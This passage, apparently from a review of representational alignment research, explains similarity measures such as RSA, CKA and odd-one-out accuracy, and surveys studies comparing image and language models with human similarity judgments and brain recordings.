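Two triangles of the same shape score 1 even if one is larger and turned on its side. The score therefore doesn't show whether individual dimensions match. For example, a human "animal" dimension might be spread over five of the model's dimensions. Because the distances are squared, a few badly placed items can lower the score a lot.

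Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from tables of dot products. After subtracting each unit's average over the items, the researcher computes the dot product of every two items, giving a table K for one system and L for the other. In its most common form,

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

This score is the cosine between the two tables, and it runs from 0 to 1. Like Procrustes R², it is unaffected by rotation and overall scale. It does change when one direction of the space is stretched more than another, and Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that it should. They prove that a score unaffected by every reversible linear transformation gives the same result for any representation with at least as many units as items, provided the items' activations are linearly independent. With a thousand units and a hundred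 pictures, such a score could not distinguish between these representations. The proof also shows why a linear probe has to be tested on objects it was not fitted to.

The directions along which items differ most dominate the CKA score, so a distinction that the network encodes weakly hardly affects it. Published CKA values also may not be comparable. In their survey of representational alignment, Muttenthaler and colleagues note that the standard estimator of CKA is biased and that the choice of estimator can change the result considerably.

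Their survey also shows how a fitted score can disagree with an unfitted one. Suppose one system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the reverse. Regression can reweight the neurons, so it scores the two systems as identical, while RSA scores them as very different. Regression is the right choice for comparing what information the systems contain, and RSA for comparing how much each part of that information counts.

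The scores often rank models similarly. Studdiford and colleagues found that RSA and CKA were highly correlated with Procrustes R² across their models. But all three use the whole arrangement of items, unlike odd-one-out accuracy.

### A case where two scores disagree

The following example ranks the six pairs of cat, dog, car and hammer from most to least alike.

| Pair | People | Model | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
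| cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| car and hammer | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| dog and car | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| cat and car | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| dog and hammer | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| cat and hammer | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83, which looks like strong agreement. The next step is to find the closest pair in each triplet and see which item is left over.

| Triplet | People's odd one out | Model's odd one out |
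|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, car | car | car |
| cat, dog, hammer | hammer | hammer |
| cat, car, hammer | cat | hammer |
| dog, car, hammer | dog | hammer |

The model and people agree on two of the four triplets. Their rankings differ only in the place of the car–hammer pair, which is second for people but fourth for the model, behind the two pairs that join the car to an animal. This reverses two of the 15 possible comparisons between pairs, so Kendall's τ_A is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. Each reversal also changes the odd one out in one triplet. People put the car with the hammer, perhaps because both are man-made, while the model puts it with the cat or the dog. The rank correlation counts the two reversals among all 15 comparisons, while odd-one-out accuracy depends only on which pair ranks highest in each triplet.

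The scores can also disagree in the other direction. A second model might rank cat and dog first and car and hammer second, as people do, but reverse the order of the other four pairs. It would agree with people on all four triplets, but its rank correlation would be only 0.43. A researcher could not learn from either score alone that the first model misplaces the car and the second misorders the four pairs that span the two groups.

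### Reading a score against chance and the noise ceiling

A raw score means little without chance and the noise ceiling beside it, which for THINGS are 33.3% and about 67.2%. Dividing a score by the ceiling is misleading, because a model that guesses would then reach 50% of it. A better measure is

(score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

A model with 50% accuracy is then 49% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Dividing by the ceiling alone would give 74%.

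The ceiling also depends on what counts as the right answer. In THINGS, a model has to match individual answers. Linhardt and colleagues instead score models against the majority answer to each triplet, so a perfect model would get 100%. An average person agrees with the majority 82% of the time, which they use as a reference figure, but a model could exceed it. Guessing gives 50% on these anchored triplets.

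For RSA, guessing gives a correlation of zero on average, but small tables can produce high correlations by chance. To test for this, researchers can shuffle the item labels in one table many times and count how often the correlation is at least as high as the real one. Four items have only 24 possible orderings. The 0.83 above is the highest correlation among them, so its p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04, the lowest possible with four items.

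The ceiling for RSA is a range, and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) describes how to find both ends. The upper bound is the highest average correlation with the participants' tables that any model could reach. Researchers compute it using the one table that fits all the participants best, which for Spearman's ρ is the average of their ranked tables. For the lower bound, they correlate each participant's table with the average of everyone else's.

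The upper bound is too high because the average includes each participant's own noise. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) measures this problem in brain recordings. Before a picture appeared, when the recordings could contain nothing about it, the upper bound still averaged 0.128, while the lower bound was 0.000. The study therefore divides model scores by the lower bound, which makes models look better. If a model scores 0.30 and the bounds are 0.40 and 0.50, it reaches 75% of the lower bound and 60% of the upper bound.

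The ceiling also helps researchers decide what to do next. As *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) explains, if the best model falls short of the ceiling, there is room for a better one. If a model reaches a low ceiling, the data are too noisy to tell good models apart, and researchers need more sensitive measurements before they can conclude much about the model.

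## How closely do image models match people, and where do they differ?

In 2018, Joshua Peterson, Joshua Abbott and Thomas Griffiths compared five image networks with people's similarity ratings for six sets of 120 images. The networks' similarities correlated with the ratings, and the correlations rose when the researchers gave each unit its own weight. The similarity of images i and j is then

s_ij = Σ_k w_k x_ik x_jk

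where x_ik is the value of unit k for image i, and w_k is a weight fitted to people's ratings. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary dot product. The method is a simpler version of the linear probe, because it can stretch or shrink units but can't mix them.

Three years later, Brett Roads and Bradley Love collected similarity judgments for ImageNet photographs and scored 12 networks on how well they matched those judgments. The networks that recognized objects better often matched people worse. This result counts against the idea that networks become more humanlike as they improve, but 12 networks are too few to show which of their many differences was responsible.

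### What brings an image model closer to people

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared nearly 80 pretrained networks with the THINGS judgments and the two sets of arrangement data. The networks included ImageNet classifiers, self-supervised models, image-text models such as OpenAI's CLIP, and ViT-G/14, a very large classifier that Google trained on about three billion images. The researchers scored each network on its raw activations and again after fitting a linear probe. The table shows some of the results. For some classifiers, the two odd-one-out scores come from different layers.

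| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy, raw | Odd-one-out accuracy, probed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 (cosine objective) | ImageNet labels | 77.9% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet labels | 75.1% | 37.0% | 51.4% |
| SimCLR | ImageNet pictures, no labels | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| SwAV | ImageNet pictures, no labels | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
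| CLIP ViT-L/14 | pictures with captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | 3 billion labelled pictures | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

With raw activations, ViT-L/16 is 11% of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling and ViT-G/14 is 61% of the way.

Across all the networks, ImageNet accuracy hardly predicted agreement with people (r = 0.10). AlexNet, an early network that gets little more than half of ImageNet right, agreed with people more often than CLIP ViT-L/14 did. A test of whether the triplet format was to blame used triplets with a correct answer, in which two pictures came from one broad category, such as vehicles, and the third came from another. ImageNet accuracy predicted scores on these triplets well (r = 0.70). More accurate classifiers are thus better at finding the odd one out by category, but hardly better at matching people's choices.

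The researchers also compared networks that differed in only one respect, and found that the training objective, the quantity a network learns to optimize, had a large effect. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, scored 52.8% with an objective based on cosines, which compare directions in the activation space, and 45.8% with label smoothing, which gives the wrong categories a small share of the credit. Both versions recognized about 78% of ImageNet objects. Part of the gap may come from the readout, since the score is also based on cosines.

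Architecture, meaning how a network's units are arranged and connected, made little difference to agreement with people. Inception-V1 and NASNet-L, two classifiers trained with the same objective, scored 73.6% and 80.8% on ImageNet but were much closer on the odd-one-out task, at 50.4% and 51.7%. The number of parameters, the values a network learns, also showed no relationship with agreement.

Among self-supervised models, SimCLR and MoCo-v2 are trained to give two altered versions of one picture similar activations and to keep different pictures apart. Barlow Twins and SwAV are not trained to keep different pictures apart. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 scored 47–48%, compared with 42% for Barlow Twins and SwAV, although they are worse at recognizing ImageNet objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that contrasting a picture with others brings a model closer to people.

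The effect of training data is clearest after probing. The image-text models and ViT-G/14 all reached 60–61.5%, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly reached between 48% and 57%. CLIP ViT-L/14 gained 14 points from the probe and AlexNet gained three, which moved CLIP from behind AlexNet to ahead of it. CLIP's activations contain more of the distinctions people make, but its raw cosine similarities weight them wrongly. The probe also shrinks many of the differences between models, so a closer fit to people can make models harder to tell apart. A later section examines this trade-off.

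The probe's benefit carried over to the arrangement data, so it had evidently learned more than the quirks of the THINGS choices.

More data of the same kind seems unlikely to close the remaining gap. The image-text models were trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images, yet their probed scores were almost the same, about three points below VICE's 64%. EcoSet's designers chose its images to resemble human experience, partly to produce networks closer to human vision, but networks trained on it agreed with people less than the same architectures trained on ImageNet. The study's main limitations are that its probe was linear and that most of its networks were trained by other groups in different ways.

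Networks that generate pictures follow the same pattern. Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture step by step and was trained on LAION-5B, a set of billions of captioned images. Earlier work had found that such models make humanlike errors when used as classifiers. But the best layers reached only 43–45% on THINGS triplets, about as high as self-supervised models trained on ImageNet alone. A probe raised the scores, but only slightly above those of models trained on far less data. This is further evidence that a large dataset is not enough if the training objective doesn't push the network towards the distinctions people make.

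### Which human dimensions the networks contain

An average score can hide the fact that a network sorts animals as people do but does badly on tools. To find such differences, Muttenthaler and colleagues kept only the triplets on which VICE correctly predicts the human choice, so that a perfect model would score 100%. They then sorted the triplets into 45 groups, one for each VICE dimension. Each triplet went into the group for the dimension on which its two most similar objects had the highest combined value. For example, a triplet of a cat, a dog and a car would go into an animal group.

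With raw activations, no type of model did best on every dimension. CLIP and the other image-text models did well on one animal dimension, where ImageNet models did worst. On vehicles, ResNets trained with the cosine objective did best and image-text models were among the worst. The best ImageNet model also beat ViT-G/14 on tools, technology, paper and liquids.

The probe made the pattern more regular, with image-text models and ViT-G/14 leading on nearly every dimension except a few, such as outdoor objects and powdery things. A linear map could easily recover the food and animal dimensions from the networks. The dimensions for sports equipment and royal objects were much harder to recover, especially from networks trained only on ImageNet. One plausible reason is that a crown and a throne look nothing alike, and the knowledge that connects them is often in captions but not in pictures.

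The researchers also predicted each VICE dimension directly from the activations. For most models, the predictions explained more than 70% of the variance in the dimensions that matter most to people's choices, but the fit was worse for less important dimensions. Fewer objects have high values on the less important dimensions, so the regression has fewer examples to learn from, and the networks may still represent these dimensions despite the worse fit.

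Ambiguous triplets don't explain all the disagreements between models and people. Muttenthaler and colleagues used VICE to find the triplets on which people almost all agree. Networks trained on ImageNet got 10–30% of these wrong, while CLIP and ViT-G/14 made almost no errors. The models with the most varied training data therefore make most of their errors on harder triplets, where people also disagree more.

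Image models also generally fail to capture the hierarchy from fine to broad categories, according to *When AI “thinks” like us*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) developed AligNet to fix this, as described in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. A later section covers their results.

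### The same choice on different grounds

The comparisons so far start from human dimensions and look for them in the network. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) instead extracted dimensions from the network the way researchers extract them from people. They used the odd-one-out task with VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, and 24,102 images, 13 for each of the 1,854 THINGS objects. They computed the network's choice for each triplet from its activations, then fitted one sparse, non-negative embedding to those choices and another to the human choices. The network's embedding had 70 dimensions and the human one had 68.

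Raters looked at the images with the highest values on each dimension in both systems and labelled the dimension as semantic, visual, a mixture of the two, or unclear. A dimension is semantic if its images share a meaning, such as being animals, and visual if they share a look, such as being round or white. The mixed label is needed because many properties occur together. For example, a dimension whose top images are mostly lettuce and broccoli could be about vegetables or the colour green.

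Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while visual dimensions clearly dominated in the network. Mahner and colleagues found the same in a small set of other networks. This finding is more informative than a low agreement score because it identifies the kind of information the networks rely on more than people do.

It also means that a network and a person can make the same choice for different reasons. To find out why each system makes a choice, the researchers removed one dimension at a time from its embedding and measured how much the probability of that choice fell. The example below uses invented values and only two dimensions per system.

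| | People: food | People: red | Network: food | Network: red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strawberry | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| tomato | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| spoon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| banana | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| fire engine | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

For the strawberry, tomato and spoon, the SPoSE choice rule gives the spoon a 0.86 probability of being the odd one out in both the human embedding and the network's. Removing food from the human embedding lowers this to 0.39, close to chance, while removing red lowers it only to 0.83. In the network, removing red has the large effect and removing food the small one. This triplet would count as a success in odd-one-out accuracy, even though the two systems rely on different dimensions. That difference changes the choice for the strawberry, banana and fire engine, where people leave out the fire engine and the network leaves out the banana.

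Mahner and colleagues found cases in which the network and people picked the same image, but a visual dimension contributed most to the network's choice and a semantic dimension contributed most to people's. Odd-one-out accuracy on a limited set of triplets therefore can't show that a model will keep agreeing with people on new triplets.

Raters label each dimension after seeing only the images with the highest values on it, so a dimension that looks semantic to them may not be semantic across the rest of the images. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, but many pictures of animals had low values on it and many pictures without animals had high ones. This suggests that labelling dimensions by their top images makes a network look more like people than it is.

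### Dimensions that many networks share

If networks differ from people partly because each has its own quirks, the parts they have in common may be closer to human judgment. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, tested this with 162 image models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. They ran 22,248 THINGS images through each model and computed the similarity of every pair of images from the distance d between their activations:

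similarity = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The constant σ, chosen separately for each model, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The researchers then looked for 50 dimensions per model, with no negative values, whose dot products reproduce these similarities as closely as possible. This gave 8,100 dimensions in total.

To measure how widely models share a dimension, the researchers matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one and computed the squared cosine between matched dimensions. For example, if one model's dimension is 1 for a cat and a dog and 0 for a car and a hammer, and the matching dimension in another model is 1 only for the cat, their squared cosine is 0.5. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine with its matches in all the other models, corrected for chance.

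The scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model typically agree at about 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions are only partly shared between models. The ranking of models by universality stayed similar when the researchers replaced THINGS with ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in cluttered rooms (ρ = 0.81).

Online raters labelled 1,059 of the dimensions as semantic, visual, both or neither. They could not interpret 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. They labelled 80% of the most universal dimensions as semantic or as both semantic and visual. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* had already reported that a wide range of networks share dimensions, some semantic and others reflecting simple image statistics.

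Mahner, Lam and colleagues also found that models with more universal dimensions predict people's similarity judgments better. These models also better predicted recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, with a reported correlation of 0.74 between a model's universality and its accuracy. They suggest that shared dimensions reflect the visual world, which shapes both brains and networks, though a correlation across models can't establish this.

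Removing a dimension specific to one model damages the reconstruction of that model's own similarities about as much as removing a universal one. A network's raw similarities therefore depend partly on these model-specific dimensions, which raters usually can't interpret. A probe can shrink them, which may be one reason it helps.

### Training on a few broad categories

A network trained to tell apart 1,000 ImageNet categories has to distinguish dozens of dog breeds, which most people rarely need to do. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested whether networks match people more closely if they learn only a few broad distinctions.

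The researchers created the broad categories by running the ImageNet training pictures through an existing network and finding the direction along which its activations varied most. They divided the pictures into two equal halves along that direction. Splitting again along the direction with the next most variation gives four categories, and a third split gives eight. They trained new networks from scratch on between 2 and 64 categories, with the same architecture, pictures and training settings as a comparison network trained on the usual 1,000. For the THINGS comparison, they used RSA to compare each network with the 66-dimensional human embedding, choosing the best layer on one set of objects and scoring it on another.

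Networks trained on only eight categories agreed with people substantially more than the network trained on 1,000 categories did. They also agreed with people more than any other model tested, including CLIP and the large self-supervised model DINOv3, which were both trained on far more images.

The labels came from networks such as CLIP, so the new networks might have inherited CLIP's knowledge of which things belong together. But Mehta and Bonner found similar results with labels based on simple distinctions they had chosen by hand, and with broad categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. The categories do have to be meaningful, however. When the researchers split the pictures by raw pixels, which mostly capture brightness and contrast, agreement with brain recordings was weak.

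The score probably favours coarse training somewhat. If the THINGS objects fell into eight equal groups, only about one pair in eight would lie within a group, so a network that separates the groups could score well even if it arranged the objects within each group badly. Part of the advantage of coarse training may therefore come from getting the largest divisions right, such as living and non-living. Scores for pairs within a category, such as two animals, would show how much.

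### Are more accurate models less like people?

ImageNet accuracy and THINGS choices come from two different tasks. *More Accurate, Less Human* includes a test that measures accuracy and similarity to people on the same pictures. It covers 15 image encoders, which turn a picture into an embedding, and 30 models that answer questions about pictures in words. The models named the objects in 80 filled silhouettes, for which earlier researchers had recorded ten people's answers.

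The study measures whether a model makes errors on the same pictures as people with a score called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means the model and a person are both right or both wrong about a picture. Suppose a model and a person each get 80% right. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures. If they agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The ceiling is the average κ between pairs of the ten people.

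Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of these were as consistent with people in their errors as people are with one another. All four were proprietary, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 typically reached 78% of the consistency between people. SigLIP, an image-text model, was more accurate than people but shared little of their pattern of errors, while CLIP was about as accurate as people and nearly as consistent with them as they are with one another.

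The study's title overstates its results. Across all the models, accuracy and error consistency had a weak positive correlation (ρ = 0.38), so more accurate models were, if anything, slightly more like people on average. But accuracy is a poor guide to which models make humanlike errors. The silhouettes are the only test in the study that can separate accuracy from similarity to people, because the THINGS triplets have no correct answer apart from the one people give.

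How humanlike a model is on one test only weakly predicts how humanlike it is on another. Besides naming silhouettes, the models picked the odd one out among coloured marks like those in charts, counted the colours in a field of dots, and picked the odd one out in THINGS triplets. Correlations between the models' rankings on different tests ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. DINOv2, an earlier self-supervised model, was the best encoder on coloured marks but average on THINGS, where the best was CLIP, which was unremarkable on colour.

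On THINGS triplets, ten of the 23 proprietary models did better than CLIP. None of the seven openly available models that answer in words did reliably better than guessing; the largest of these has eight billion parameters. These comparisons mix differences between models with differences in how the study tested them. It scored encoders such as CLIP by the cosines between their embeddings, but the other models saw one numbered picture containing all three objects and had to reply in text. A low score for one of these models may therefore reflect only a failure to follow instructions, as it did for OpenELM.

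### Where the findings conflict

Mehta and Bonner's best networks beat CLIP, while Muttenthaler and colleagues found CLIP and similar models ahead of all the ImageNet networks. The difference may partly reflect how the studies compared models with people. Mehta and Bonner compared dissimilarities without fitting anything to the human data. On raw activations, Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that AlexNet beat at least one version of CLIP, and CLIP took a clear lead only after they fitted a probe to human judgments. When Mehta and Bonner fitted a model that reweighted activations to predict brain responses, the coarsely trained networks matched the 1,000-category network. They reported no such test against CLIP on people's similarity judgments. If CLIP moved ahead after a probe, coarse training would mainly have given the right weights to distinctions that larger models already contain.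 If the coarsely trained networks stayed ahead, they would contain something that CLIP lacks.

The studies also disagree about training objectives. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' comparison, changing the objective moved a network's score by up to seven points. Mahner, Lam and colleagues found that no difference in objective, architecture, training data or size explains how universal a model's dimensions are, even though models with more universal dimensions tend to agree more with people. Both findings could be true if the objective mostly changes how much weight a network gives each dimension, and has less effect on whether the dimension is present. Neither study tested this directly.

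Findings also conflict over whether networks organize objects by look or by meaning. Visual dimensions dominated in the networks that Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues examined, but 80% of the dimensions that 162 models share are at least partly semantic. Both could be true if a single network has more visual dimensions than semantic ones, but the semantic ones are more likely to recur in other networks. The studies also label dimensions differently, since the 80% includes dimensions that raters called both semantic and visual. If many of these dimensions are like the network's animal dimension, which left out many animals, the networks may agree with one another about meaning more than they agree with people.

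## How closely do language models match people's similarity judgments?

A language model might learn from text alone that cats are more like dogs than cars. Researchers test this by asking models for the same similarity judgments they ask of people. Models tend to agree with people about broad categories, but they agree less about qualities that people see or taste and about which members of a category are its best examples.

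### Ratings of sounds, colours and words

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked three OpenAI models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) to rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes are. The models received descriptions instead of the stimuli themselves. For colours, the prompt gave hex codes such as #FF0000, which specify how much red, green and blue to mix. Each prompt also included three example pairs with human ratings. The researchers averaged ten model ratings per pair and correlated the averages with human data.

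| Domain | Items | Highest reported correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 |

The models' ratings had some of the finer structure of human perception. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially alike. The models' similarity ratings fell as notes moved further apart, but rose sharply at exactly 12 semitones, which is one octave. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour wheel.

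The three highest scores are in domains that numbers describe exactly, while tastes and instruments are identified only by name. Some of the agreement may therefore come from comparing numbers. A model can work out that 74 decibels is closer to 73 than to 71 without knowing how loud any of them sounds.

Marjieh and colleagues collected the pitch and consonant ratings themselves, so those ratings could not have been in the models' training data. They also correlated the ratings from one half of their participants with those from the other half, which gave 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, and concluded that GPT-4 was on par with people. For consonants this is too generous, because two noisy halves correlate less with each other than either does with the true average. A perfect model would correlate with each half at about √0.46 = 0.68, and GPT-4 reached 0.57. For pitch, the same calculation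 gives 0.95, which is close to GPT-4's 0.92.

Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024; *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*) asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, how related 67 words for common objects are to one another. They used RSA to compare the answers with ratings from eight people. They also had models that accept pictures rate photographs, and used 55 of the objects for comparisons with the human THINGS embedding. GPT-4o came closest to the human average. The researchers also ran each model on the words 24 times to imitate a group of participants, addressing it by a different title and surname each time, such as "Ms. Garcia" or "Dr. Kim". No model reproduced the differences between real people, and the models matched any single person only moderately. A developer who replaces human raters with a model can therefore hope for something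 like the average rating, but not a realistic spread of ratings.

### Asking models the THINGS questions

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison. The researchers gave the 4.7 million THINGS triplets to two models that are now several generations old. ChatGPT-3.5 received the name and a short definition of each object. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a multimodal model from Google, received the three photographs side by side, with instructions similar to those given to people. The researchers then fitted a SPoSE embedding to each model's choices and kept 66 dimensions to match the human embedding.

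| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the same system's new choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Progress from guessing to the ceiling | 74% | 74% | 91% |
| Objects placed in the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

The first row shows how well each embedding predicts further choices by the system it came from, not how well models agree with people. Gemini's 63.4% therefore means that its choices are fairly regular, whether or not they are like ours. The models' ceilings are hard to interpret because they are far below 100%. The researchers asked the same questions 14 to 25 times with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, almost at zero, which should produce nearly identical answers.

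For the category test, Du and colleagues averaged the positions of the objects in each of 18 categories, such as tools and vehicles, and assigned each object to the category with the nearest average. Guessing would get about 10% right. ChatGPT's embedding was more accurate than Gemini's, although Gemini was given pictures of the objects. One likely reason is that the definitions given to ChatGPT often name the category, as in "a small hand tool with a handle".

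Language models' similarity judgments agree moderately to strongly with people's. Du and colleagues collected choices on every triplet of 48 objects from two open models and correlated the resulting similarities with people's. The correlation was 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model with seven billion parameters, and 0.51 for Llama 3.1, which was given definitions of the objects. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini matched people's judgments more closely than image-only models did. In a small test on 2,171 triplets, GPT-4's choices still differed notably from people's.

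### Which human dimensions the models share

Du and colleagues counted a model's dimension as matching a human one if the two dimensions' values across the 1,854 objects correlated above 0.4. This is a loose standard, because two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. With a threshold of 0.2 (4% shared variance), they found 38 dimensions common to people and both models, including ones for animals, food, electronics and transport.

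The human dimensions without a counterpart in either model were mostly visual, such as white, red, black, tubular and spherical. ChatGPT had no colour or shape dimensions. Gemini had some for shape and texture, such as round and grainy, but none for a specific colour. The models also divided some categories more finely than people did. ChatGPT had separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. Du and colleagues point out that people can tell vegetables from nuts, and that the human embedding may cover both with a broader food dimension.

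These gaps affected ChatGPT's choices on some triplets, where people relied mostly on a dimension such as "red" while ChatGPT relied on one such as "protective" and picked a different object. The image classifier VGG-16 had the opposite bias, with more visual dimensions than people.

ChatGPT lacks colour dimensions partly because it was given definitions of the objects instead of photographs. Someone who sees a photograph of a red mug can group it with a fire engine, but the definition of a mug doesn't mention red. Du and colleagues found that language models matched people more closely when given descriptions of the particular photographs. Gemini was given the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black, so missing visual information can't explain its results. Newer models may have closed some of this gap, since the best of them now beat CLIP on THINGS triplets.

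### The link to brain data

Du and colleagues also compared the embeddings with brain scans of four people who had looked at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. Those scenes had no positions in the 66 dimensions, so the researchers had to predict their positions. For the human embedding and both models' embeddings, they fitted a regression from CLIP's embeddings of the THINGS objects to each dimension, then applied it to the scenes.

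In a comparison of similarity tables for small patches of the brain, ChatGPT's embedding did about 60% as well as the human one, and Gemini's about 85%. With a regression fitted for each voxel, ChatGPT's embedding did 90% as well as the human one, and Gemini's nearly matched it. Since only the regression can reweight the dimensions, the smaller gap suggests that ChatGPT's dimensions carry much of the information needed to predict brain activity, but in the wrong proportions.

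CLIP accounts for some of this success, because every prediction uses its embeddings. But in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, the human and Gemini embeddings predicted responses better than CLIP's own embedding, so their dimensions do contribute. ChatGPT's embedding, like CLIP's, did worse than those two. The brain evidence is therefore much stronger for Gemini, the model that saw pictures, than for ChatGPT.

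### What makes one language model closer to people than another

Comparing two models can't show which of their many differences affect how well they match people's judgments. Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 open models with about 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They built an embedding from each model's answers and used Procrustes R² to measure how closely it matched the human embedding. They related each feature of the models to this score separately, then put all the features into one regression, which explained 78% of the variation in scores between models.

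| Feature | On its own | Coefficient with other features included |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | t = 5.11 | 0.13 |
| Numbers used to represent each token | r = 0.54 | 0.048 |
| Longest text the model can take in | r = 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Attention heads per layer | r = 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Parameters | r = 0.45 | no reliable effect |
| Amount of training text | r = 0.33 | no reliable effect |
| Training on images | t = 0.34, no reliable effect | −0.102 |

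Instruction tuning had the largest effect. The t value is the difference between tuned and untuned models divided by its standard error, and a value above 5 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The coefficient of 0.13 is probably in units of R², which would mean that tuning increases the explained variance in the human embedding by about 13 percentage points.

Developers have published some models at several stages of training, which allows a more direct comparison. The average R² was 0.27 before tuning, 0.33 after training on example answers, and 0.37 after further training on which of two answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did not raise the average further (0.36). Individual models did not always follow this pattern. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.36 to 0.30 after training on example answers, and OLMo 7B fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after reinforcement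 learning. The highest score at any of these stages was 0.42, which leaves 58% of the variance in the human embedding unexplained.

Studdiford and colleagues found that tuning pulls items of the same category closer together, which they take as a sign that it makes a model's representations more humanlike. But they inferred the representations from the models' answers, and tuning trains a model to answer questions. An untuned model that continues the text instead of choosing an item would give noisy answers, which lower R² however humanlike its representations are. Testing the activations of the same models would help show whether tuning changes the representations or only makes the answers less noisy. A later section compares activations with answers.

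Agreement also depended on the concept. Models were closer to people on furniture and containers than on animals and food. They were also closer on concrete things and typical members of a category, and further away on words with several meanings. The difficulty with ambiguous words may be partly because people saw photographs while the models read only words. For example, one of the 128 concepts is "bow", meaning the knot in a shoelace. A model that took it for the weapon would misjudge its similarity to other concepts even if it knew both meanings well.

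A model's scores on standard ability tests only partly predict how well it agrees with people. The correlation between test score and agreement (R²) was 0.74 for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult and varied tasks, 0.71 for a test of general knowledge, and 0.36 for MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. Even a correlation of 0.74 leaves 45% of the variation in agreement unexplained. GPT-5.4 reportedly scores 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, but some open models with much lower scores agreed with people more. So did some very simple systems, including fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to surround it. However, the researchers took fastText's similarities directly from those numbers, so it didn't have to follow instructions or answer in a set format.

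### Do larger models agree more?

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) found that larger models are closer to people. This seems to contradict the 77-model study, in which parameter count had no reliable effect in the regression.

Hong and colleagues had 20 people and five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3) rate 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs from eight spoken stories on ten qualities, including motion, time, emotion and animacy. They had also recorded the brain activity of one person telling the stories and 22 people listening to them. They tested how well each set of ratings accounted for the listeners' brain activity following the speaker's, beyond the effect of the sound itself. The larger models were closer to people in their ratings and in which qualities explained this link between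 speaker and listeners. The biggest remaining differences were in animacy, emotion and how social a word's meaning is.

The two results are compatible, because parameter count also predicted agreement in the 77-model study when Studdiford and colleagues considered it alone (r = 0.45). It lost its effect only when the regression included other features, which overlap with size. For example, parameter count depends heavily on how many numbers a model uses for each token, which did have an effect of its own. The result therefore suggests that adding parameters doesn't bring a model closer to people if the other measured features stay the same, but it doesn't show that size is irrelevant. Such adjustments can even reverse an effect. The effect of attention heads changed from clearly positive to slightly negative.

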